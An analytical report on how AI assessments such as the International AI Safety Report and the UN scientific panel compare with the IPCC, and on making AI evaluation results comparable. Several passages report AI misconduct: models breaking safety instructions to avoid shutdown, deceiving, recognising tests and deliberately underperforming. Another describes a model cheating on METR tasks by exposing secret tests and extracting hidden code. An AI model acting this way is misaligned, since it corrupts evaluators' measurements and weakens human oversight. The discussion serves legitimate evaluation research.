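Strong demand for particular model runs by a deadline takes computing time and staff away from other work. In the first survey, one group said it was willing to contribute to the seventh assessment but would find it difficult to both serve the IPCC and advance the science on the proposed timetable.

CMIP6 had already overloaded modelling centres. Dingley, O'Rourke and colleagues (2024) report in *CMIP Annual Report 2023-2024* that the burden led to problems with the data and poor documentation. They add that putting every specialist project on the same timeline made it harder for the projects to respond to new scientific questions. The IPCC did not cause all of these problems, since CMIP's own data requests were large and kept changing.

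In the open survey, CMIP asked the specialist projects how it could make sure the Fast Track was "not detrimental" to them. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) reports that one respondent asked CMIP not to imply that only Fast Track runs would matter to the seventh assessment, and wanted centres to run full sets of specialist experiments early enough for the IPCC to consider them. Another asked CMIP to keep the Fast Track small, so that centres would have resources left for the specialist projects. CMIP's question invited answers like these, so they don't show how widespread the worry was. But the worry was reasonable, because a centre that can run 3,000 simulated years, and has promised to put the Fast Track first, may have no resources left for the specialist projects until after the deadline.

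Researchers who simulate past climates had to change an experiment to fit CMIP's Fast Track. Their simulations often run for many centuries, until the model's climate settles. Brierley (2024) told fellow researchers in the palaeoclimate comparison project that CMIP had said such long runs were not feasible for the Fast Track. It includes a 100-year run instead, in which the Earth's orbit changes abruptly to what it was 127,000 years ago. The reasoning was that Arctic sea ice responds quickly enough for 100 years to show whether a model loses its summer ice, as evidence from that period suggests it should. One modelling centre had tried the experiment and found that the winter maximum of sea ice needed several centuries to give a reliable signal. The long runs are still part of CMIP7, without the early deadline. Brierley also urged colleagues attending a forthcoming conference to visit CMIP's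 stand and say how excited they were about the palaeoclimate simulations, to remind the organisers how large their community was.

An assessment can also favour old questions. One respondent to the first survey pointed out that experiments widely used in the last IPCC report might not be the ones needed for the next. Another wanted more experiments on emerging issues. The tight deadline makes the problem worse if centres use older models to meet it. Some centres admitted that a CMIP6-generation model would produce results little different from those already in the archive.

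CMIP has responded in the current phase by making the Fast Track optional and giving specialist projects separate timetables. A centre can join a specialist project without running any Fast Track experiments, and the projects can still use CMIP's common inputs, data standards and archive. The organisers have said repeatedly that their selection of Fast Track experiments reflects timing and is not a ranking of scientific value. They also shortened the list after the consultations. Running the entire final Fast Track, including the core, would take a centre 6,998 simulated years, compared with 7,478 in the February 2024 proposal. For comparison, the UK's Met Office Hadley Centre contributed 60,000 simulated years to CMIP6, although part of that total will have been repeat runs of the same experiments.

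Some respondents thought CMIP had the wrong solution. One centre called the Fast Track a step back towards a centralised effort that was "going to please no-one". It wanted each specialist project to name its own most important runs, and the IPCC to use whatever was available when its authors wrote. That would protect the projects' independence, but make the authors less likely to find the same experiments from many models. Another centre instead asked CMIP to define the Fast Track plainly as an operational service and keep it small, so that the centre could get back to developing its next model and use that for research.

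Groups are drawn to the IPCC's deadline even if CMIP does not require them to meet it. Nine specialist projects or advisory groups replied as organisations to the open survey, and all but one of those that answered the question about timing planned to keep to the Fast Track timeline. The exception considered itself too small. Five of the nine had experiments in the Fast Track proposal, so they are hardly typical, but the other four did not have that reason to hurry. Modellers also seem to want to keep some link with the IPCC. CMIP received 318 responses to a community survey after its sixth phase, and a WCRP presentation of the lessons for CMIP7 listed "Retain alignment to IPCC in some form" directly above reducing the burden on centres.

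### The IPCC's share

At most, this evidence supports the claim that the IPCC leads many centres to run the scenarios and some other experiments sooner than they otherwise would, and at least a few to use a different model. The IPCC is probably also one reason centres and their funders devote so much computing time to these experiments. The second premise therefore holds in its weak form, because without a report some centres would do the work differently and a few would probably do less of it.

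There is no good evidence that the IPCC brings in centres that would otherwise stay out of CMIP, or that CMIP would collapse without it. Most centres already have a climate model, a scientific use for the comparison and a government that wants projections. The IPCC gives these centres a common deadline and another argument for funding.

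## What the two AI assessment reports are asked to do and what evidence they use

Climate modelling centres can plan around the IPCC because governments have kept it going for decades, but AI testers have no assessment that is as well established. The UN panel comes closest, since the General Assembly has asked it for a report every year, but it depends on donations and governments may reconsider its mandate as early as late 2027. The International AI Safety Report has a longer record, but governments have less reason to pay attention to it. The third premise was that an AI assessment has, or could have, the standing and regularity to create demand for evaluations. Neither assessment has both yet, so for now the premise holds only in the sense that one could.

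The idea of an IPCC for AI is older than either report. In 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the IPCC. It began work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, which ran projects on particular topics and did not write regular assessments. The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a scientific panel in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. By then a summit in Britain had led to a separate effort.

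### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began with world leaders' request for an evidence base on general-purpose AI at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the report's second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An interim report came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the web page for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, as the series was first called. The team issued two shorter Key Updates in late 2025 and the second full edition in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

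Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. The lead writers in 2026 were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. The whole writing team had more than 30 members. A few members work for organisations that test AI models, such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research. Nine of the secretariat's staff came from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio is affiliated with.

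Governments take part mainly through an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the European Union and the UN, nominated its members. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not among the nominating countries. The panel comments on a full draft, as do senior academics, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No reviewer can insist on a change, because the writers have full discretion and use the comments "where appropriate".

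The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than its predecessor. It drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel, and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Evaluations of frontier models suit this scope fairly well, because a tester can at least try to find out whether a model would help with a cyberattack but can't measure AI's effect on copyright by testing a model.

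### The UN panel

The United Nations traces its panel to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. After an open call, the UN Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates and the General Assembly appoints them. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa,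 a journalist from the Philippines.

The General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research in one report a year and to write thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Like the IPCC's reports, the annual report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

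The panel's members took office in February 2026, first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It leaves wider consultation with outside experts for later. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). That year's Dialogue will be in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology, which usually meets in May. The panel may therefore have only about ten months after the preliminary report to finish the full one.

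The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI. The panel takes this to rule out autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological misuse. It can still assess whether a model would help a terrorist group. The limit is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an army as to a criminal. Defence and intelligence agencies may also hold some of the best evidence on such models.

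### How the two reports differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requests the report | Member governments | Leaders at the 2023 summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| How regular it is | A full assessment every five to seven years | Two full editions 13 months apart, each before a summit | Every year |
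| Who pays | Governments, through voluntary contributions | Not set out in the 2026 edition; UK and Quebec institutes supply the secretariat | The UN from existing resources, plus voluntary donors |
| Whether governments must consider it | No, but the Paris Agreement's stocktake uses it | No | No, but the panel presents it to them each year |

The IPCC is intergovernmental because governments are its members and approve what it publishes. Governments created the UN panel, but they have no say over the text of its report. The panel's members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government, and no member has to endorse every point. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN. The Safety Report has no government members either, although the British government owns the copyright and employs most of the secretariat.

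A government that dislikes a finding in either AI report can therefore reply that the experts were speaking for themselves. Governments also set the outline of IPCC reports, but not of these two. The UN panel chooses its own subjects. It plans thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and perhaps on space, quantum technology, legal systems and financial markets. It names no brief on evaluations of frontier models, but it says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments that wanted such a brief could ask for one.

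A yearly report would in some ways suit testers better than the IPCC's cycle, because a team that missed one cut-off could aim for the next one twelve months later. This advantage depends on the panel continuing. The General Assembly may decide whether it does during a review of the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. By then the panel should have published one comprehensive report. A laboratory planning a single test for 2027 can reasonably count on the panel being there to read the results, but it can't count on that for a five-year series of tests built around the annual report.

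A fixed date may also suit the subject poorly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop about estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from AI. Most participants agreed that these estimates need updating when the evidence changes, for example because a developer releases a much more capable model, and not just on a fixed schedule. Thematic briefs and Key Updates allow for this. But testers have no date to work towards if a brief can appear at any time, so keeping an AI assessment current can make it less useful as a deadline.

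The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which means without a new budget, and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or help in kind towards the first year's work. The panel's secretariat writes that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. With only four donors, the loss of one might delay a report. None of these donors is an AI developer, and a gift from one would be awkward because the panel assesses developers' products.

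The IPCC has kept operating on voluntary funding, even though governments can withhold their contributions, as they can with the UN panel. But governments have negotiated over the IPCC's reports for more than three decades and would be embarrassed to let it collapse. The UN panel is too new to have that protection.

Governments have no duty to act on either AI report. At the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report, Secretary-General António Guterres said governments could no longer claim they did not know, and told them "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The formal route from the panel to a decision is long. In 2027 the co-chairs of the Dialogue will consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance, to inform the review of the Compact. The resolution lists summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders as material for the co-chairs to take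 into account, but does not list the panel's report separately. The panel's findings may therefore reach those talks as a few paragraphs in the summary of a two-day meeting.

The IPCC's deadlock over its timeline is a sign of its standing, because governments are arguing over reports that could affect the 2028 stocktake. No similarly important decision yet depends on the date of an AI assessment.

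### Where the figures on general capability come from

Both AI reports rely on existing research, apart from forecasts and scenarios that outside bodies prepared for the 2026 Safety Report. The most prominent figures on trends in general capability come from Epoch AI and from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) work on their own.

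The UN panel begins its review of the evidence with a chart, adapted from Epoch AI's data, of the best published scores on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the top score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI models, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

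A line of best scores joins results from different models, and possibly from different testers using different harnesses. This hardly matters for the panel's purpose, because a tester's choice of prompt and temperature might move a GPQA-Diamond score by a few points but would not produce a 59-point gain. The same data would be much less reliable for deciding which of two current models is better, and most of what a regulator wants to know about a new model involves differences smaller than 59 points.

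Another of the panel's charts shows two measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. The leading score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by 15.3 points a year since. The second is METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. In Epoch AI's analysis, the time horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since.

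Epoch AI compiles both the index and the chart of best scores from much the same kind of test, so neither independently confirms the other. METR's measurements are separate, but they cover a narrower range of work. The panel also uses Epoch AI's data to chart technology companies' spending and AI developers' revenue. If Epoch AI lost its funding or made a serious mistake, it would affect much of the panel's picture of how fast AI is advancing.

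Bengio and colleagues also rely on METR. They report that the best systems could complete half of the software tasks that took people just over two hours, and 80% of those that took about 25 minutes. They also report that the length of tasks systems could complete doubled roughly every seven months over six years. They warn that METR's tasks leave out messy features of real work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

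Policymakers who read only one of the two reports could come away with very different expectations. If the time horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon starts at two hours and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 22 hours after two years. If it doubles every 4.6 months, it reaches about 74 hours, or nine working days. Both forecasts use METR's measurements, but they differ mainly because one uses the trend over the whole period and the other uses the trend since late 2024. An assessment can therefore present the same test results to governments as steady progress or as a sharp acceleration.

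The AI reports accept evidence much closer to publication than climate assessments do. The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, about two months before it came out. The UN panel's report uses benchmark data up to the spring of 2026, which leaves a similar gap before its publication in July. For the IPCC's 2021 report, researchers had to submit their papers 19 months before the report came out. AI testers can therefore finish a few months before a report is published and still have their results considered. But nothing in either AI report suggests that METR or Epoch AI worked to its deadline. They publish new figures as new models appear, and the reports used what was available.

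### Evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

Developers supply more of the evidence on dangerous capabilities. For cyberattacks, the executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report refers to a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which competition this was, who ran it, or whether the organiser had planted the vulnerabilities. The summary's evidence that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations comes from security analyses by AI companies.

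The UN panel had newer material, mostly about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The panel also compares scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities. It reports 83.1% for the latest models and 22.6% for those of a year earlier, but does not give a source for the scores or say who ran the tests.

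Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a partial check from outside the company. It used advanced models to look for flaws and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000%, although by its own numbers the increase was at least 1,300%. The error is harmless, but a review as long as the IPCC's would probably have caught it. Mozilla's evidence is persuasive because a browser developer has little reason to invent bugs in its own product. But we can't tell from it how many of those bugs another model, or a team of people with the same budget, would have found.

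The 2026 Safety Report's main claim about biological weapons is that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The developers ran or commissioned those tests and decided how to respond. The results are also easy to misread, because failing to rule out a danger is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none, and developers may have used different standards for ruling it out.

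An uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with access to a model than without it, could narrow the range. Jackson and colleagues describe developers and outside evaluators already using these studies, for example to see how much novice hackers gain. They are slower and more expensive than a benchmark because testers have to recruit people. The UN panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the risk from biological and chemical misuse. It says AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that scientists have a poor understanding of how large the danger is and under what conditions it would arise.

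The two reports differ in emphasis on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues state that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The UN panel stresses that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some models have broken safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid being shut down. It also describes deception by AI models as "increasingly observed in practice", citing a 2024 survey of examples by Park and colleagues, which could not have measured a trend continuing into 2026.

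Both reports point out that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. The UN panel cites experiments on this by Needham and colleagues (2025), as well as work by van der Weij and colleagues (2025), who found that models can deliberately underperform. Reassuring results therefore need more scrutiny than alarming ones. If a model can recognise a test of dangerous abilities and hold back, a low score is poor evidence that it is safe. A high score is harder to fake in this way, though a model can get one by memorising the answers or exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

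The two reports share one further measurement, METR's RE-Bench, which tests how well AI agents do AI research. Agents outperform human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks. The UN panel adds that models have improved since METR published the results, so the figures are a minimum. The panel would presumably have used a newer run of the test if it had known of one. A standing arrangement to repeat a few such tests before each report would provide more current results.

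### Missing standards and independent tests

According to the UN panel, companies largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. AI models do not undergo standardised independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft. Without it, the panel writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

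Its cited source for this passage is the 2026 Safety Report, so the two assessments agree here partly because one draws on the other. They also share people. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and IPCC authors cite one another too, but it means a government should not count the two reports as separate judgments on the state of AI testing.

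The UN panel also complains that developers set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk without standardised evaluation or outside verification, that countries lack comparable evaluation standards, and that tests of AI agents are hard to reproduce. It argues that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, environment and users. That would make tests more realistic, but also more expensive and harder to standardise. The panel acknowledges that few organisations have invested enough to build realistic tests. Some methods for detecting dishonesty need access to a model's internal workings, which developers of closed models would have to grant.

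Bengio and colleagues focus on what test results mean. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test performance does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Results depend heavily on the questions and prompts used, so it is very difficult to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous. Most developers neither track nor disclose whether benchmark questions were in a model's training data. They also note that there is no widely accepted way to classify capabilities and no continuously updated overview of them, and they include their own report among the "static snapshots".

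Benchmarks are also heavily skewed towards English. In one evaluation that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. This skew matters more for an international assessment than for any single developer. Passing a safety test in English may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in Amharic, and the UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

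All of this would help a reader argue for better testing more than it would help a tester decide what to do next. The UN panel's report ends with a list of seven areas in which the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions: productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and effects on individuals and society. Evaluation of frontier models is not on the list, but this may not mean much, because the panel describes the list as examples and discusses testing at length elsewhere. Still, a tester could not work out from the list which models to test, on what, or by when.

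The evidence gaps listed in each section of the Safety Report are more relevant, because they are meant to guide research. However, they describe what nobody knows without specifying a test. CMIP's organisers had many past IPCC reports from which to guess what the IPCC would want, whereas AI testers have only two full Safety Reports and a preliminary UN report. The time horizon is probably the measure that future editions are most likely to use again.

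### Consensus and political pressure

More government involvement would make an AI assessment more like the IPCC, and some specialists think that would make it worse. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would draw on many independently developed risk models and give policymakers a single overview. But they thought the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted low estimates of risk, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change "relative to the upper range of model projections".

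The complaint about pressure is plausible. During line-by-line approval, a government can have an unwelcome sentence made vaguer or removed without making the text false, and the scientists' check for consistency with the chapters would not necessarily prevent this. The complaint about understatement is weaker. The IPCC had good scientific reasons in 2021 to give less weight to the models that projected the most warming, and relying on them would have exaggerated future warming. Showing that consensus biases a report downwards would require comparing old projections with what later happened, or the scientists' draft of a summary with the version that governments approved, and Jackson and colleagues do neither.

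There is good reason to expect more pressure on AI assessments than on climate reports. Frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems as low, and the most influential governments are often those that host the developers. Climate reports affect whole industries, but they rarely assess a single company's upcoming product.

Governments cannot edit either of the current AI reports, but they could put pressure on the UN panel because they nominate candidates, appoint its members and, in some cases, fund it. Companies could put pressure on the Safety Report because they review it and control much of its evidence. The UN panel's 40 members must also reach a broad consensus, and vague sentences are usually the easiest for them to agree on.

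In the preliminary report, the panel nevertheless warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the United Nations press release, Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. A sceptic might worry that the assessments are biased towards overstating the risks, because Bengio has warned publicly for years about catastrophic risks from AI and holds a leading position in both. The other members and reviewers are a check on his influence, but no one with a different view leads a separate international assessment.

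The argument for involving governments is that they could help an assessment body win trust and get the information it needs. Jackson and colleagues report that a small, specialised body might be more effective day to day but could struggle to do either. Outside testers of AI models depend on developers' permission, and a body backed by governments may be better placed to ask for it. It could also call on those governments' AI safety institutes. The experts also saw a role for governments in collecting incident reports. Jackson and colleagues say the right balance between broad participation and independence depends on the purpose, and they do not recommend one design.

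An AI assessment may be able to influence researchers' plans without exposing its wording to as much political pressure as the IPCC faces. Governments put pressure on the IPCC's wording mainly at the end, when they approve the summary. Researchers' plans depend mostly on the schedule, outline and budget, which governments settle at the beginning. An AI assessment could ask governments to commit to those and leave the text to its authors. However, governments might care less about a report whose wording they could not negotiate, and they could still fight over its timetable, as they have at the IPCC.

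## What makes AI evaluation results comparable and citable

Government testers have already made AI evaluations comparable on a small scale, using an open model, shared code and weekly meetings. Most published results for frontier models fall well short of that. The fourth premise, that testers can make evaluations comparable and citable enough for experts to assess, holds for ordinary capabilities such as mathematics and programming, provided that testers keep full records and let others see them. It is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because often nobody wants to release the records reviewers would need.

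### What has to match

A mismatch in any of eight elements can make it hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models. Testers can correct some mismatches afterwards if they kept complete records, but others require rerunning the test.

| Element | What goes wrong if it differs | How to correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One set may be harder, or a model may have seen the questions in training | Give both models the same unseen tasks |
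| Model version | The developer may have updated the model, or a host may serve a compressed copy | Rerun the test on the intended version |
| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability | Rerun with safeguards on for both models, or off for both |
| Harness | One model may have better tools or a better memory | Run one model on both harnesses and measure the effect |
| Computing budget | A model with more time to reason usually scores higher | Recount from the logs at the smaller budget |
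| Attempts | Ten tries give a model more chances than one | Recount, if the tester recorded every attempt |
| Scoring | Testers may disagree about what counts as success | Score the saved answers again by one rule |
| Date | Test questions leak, and hosts change their settings | Repeat the older test alongside the new one |

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

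1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so one tester could honestly report 20% and another 89% for the same model. The higher figure makes sense for measuring hacking ability, because a hacker can keep trying and usually knows when a break-in has worked. It would greatly overstate the reliability of a model that gives medical advice, because the patient can't tell which of the ten answers is right.

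In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimate how AI agents would have scored on hacking tasks with a smaller computing budget. The agents' logged runs had a limit of 2.5 or 5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. For a smaller limit, the researchers recounted these runs, treating a run as a success only if the agent had solved the task within that many tokens. This assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way under the smaller limit, which may be wrong for a model that paces itself.

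In its guidance for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring all models' answers by the same criteria. Whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. If a tester wants to know what each model can do at its best, a common prompt may be unfair because the same wording can work better for some models than others. Climate modellers have less trouble with this because inputs such as carbon dioxide levels are numbers, so their effect doesn't depend on wording.

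### Two harnesses and two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

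ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every developer's models. In this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

The two main scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Astra got 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting, two levels lower. ARC Prize ran every combination, so a reader can separate the two effects.

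| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness affected scores more than the effort setting did. But no single correction would convert a Standard score into a Provider Adapter score, because the gap between them ranges from 36 to 81 points for one model on one benchmark. More effort does not consistently raise the score either, since Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

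OpenAI had reported the same kind of effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was better than its original score suggested, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

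News sites compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard one, and admits that TNW had published the comparison itself. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, though the mistaken comparison exaggerated its size.

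ARC Prize will now report both kinds of score and label each, which seems right because both are useful. Someone comparing models from different developers should use the Standard score. The Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what a paying customer gets, but it measures the model together with its developer's memory features. It can also barely distinguish Astra from a better model. An assessment that charts the best published score each year, as the UN panel's report does with Epoch AI's data, would need to use the same harness every year.

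### How to score a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time: about 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. All three used the same model, tasks and harness, and differed only in how METR scored cheating.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better result. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same agent harness.

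METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the attempts gives 71 hours, but this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

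The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. That is about 21 months of progress at the recent rate in the UN panel's report, one doubling every 4.6 months. The choice of figure also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

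METR's usual rule of counting shortcuts as failures is sensible for someone who wants to know whether the model will do the work as instructed. But it probably underestimates ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. Counting every shortcut as a success probably overestimates ability, because the model might have failed without the shortcut. Leaving these attempts out also skews the results if models cheat most on tasks they find difficult, since the remaining attempts will include too many easy tasks.

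A second tester could apply METR's rule and still get a different number. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and a tester can only mark down the cheating it detects.

METR dealt with the problem much as the IPCC dealt with the climate models that ran too hot, by looking at other evidence. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Assessment writers could do the same, but only if METR told them that the 11.3-hour figure depended on a contested rule, because the figure would look as solid as any other in a table of time horizons.

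### When a lead is too small to count

Even when testers use identical protocols, the weaker of two models can score higher by chance. Suppose one tester gives model A 200 tasks from a pool, and it solves 124 (62%). Another tester gives model B a separate sample of 200 tasks from the same pool, and it solves 116 (58%).

If a model has a probability p of solving a task drawn at random, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root:

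SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For model A this is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. For model B it is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The samples are separate, so the two variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√(3.4² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points

Model A's four-point lead over model B is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the lead) runs from B being almost six points better to A being almost 14 points better. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of four points or more, in either direction, about 40% of the time. The testers therefore can't say which model is better. Each model would need to be tested on about 1,200 tasks for a four-point gap to be twice its standard error.

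Giving both models the same 200 tasks helps, because they will tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Suppose both solve 110 tasks, neither solves 70, only A solves 14, and only B solves 6. The scores are still 62% and 58%. If b is the number that only A solves and c the number that only B solves, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which gives √(20 − 64/200) / 200, or about 2.2 points. The interval now runs from just below zero to a little over eight points. A's lead looks more likely to be real, but it still just misses the usual standard. Had the models disagreed on only 12 tasks, with ten going A's way, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the lead would pass.

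Using the same tasks reduces the standard error only if tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which is usually the case. If A's and B's results were independent, the models would disagree on about 96 of the 200 tasks and the standard error would be back at 4.9 points. Using the same tasks also rules out the possibility that one model was given a harder sample.

Under the network's guidance, testers adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results from another, since otherwise they may tune the prompt to the questions they report. As a rule of thumb, they keep only 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, or about 50 out of 200. In the example with separate samples, this would double the standard error of the difference to almost ten points.

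These formulas account only for random error. If a harness erases one model's memory after every move, running more tasks will make the result more precise but won't correct the bias.

### The joint testing exercises

The best evidence on what it takes to match protocols comes from three exercises by the network of government testers then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

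On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US institute scored 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The model had not changed and the questions were public, so the institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and their software extracted the final answer differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the largest gap between institutes fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

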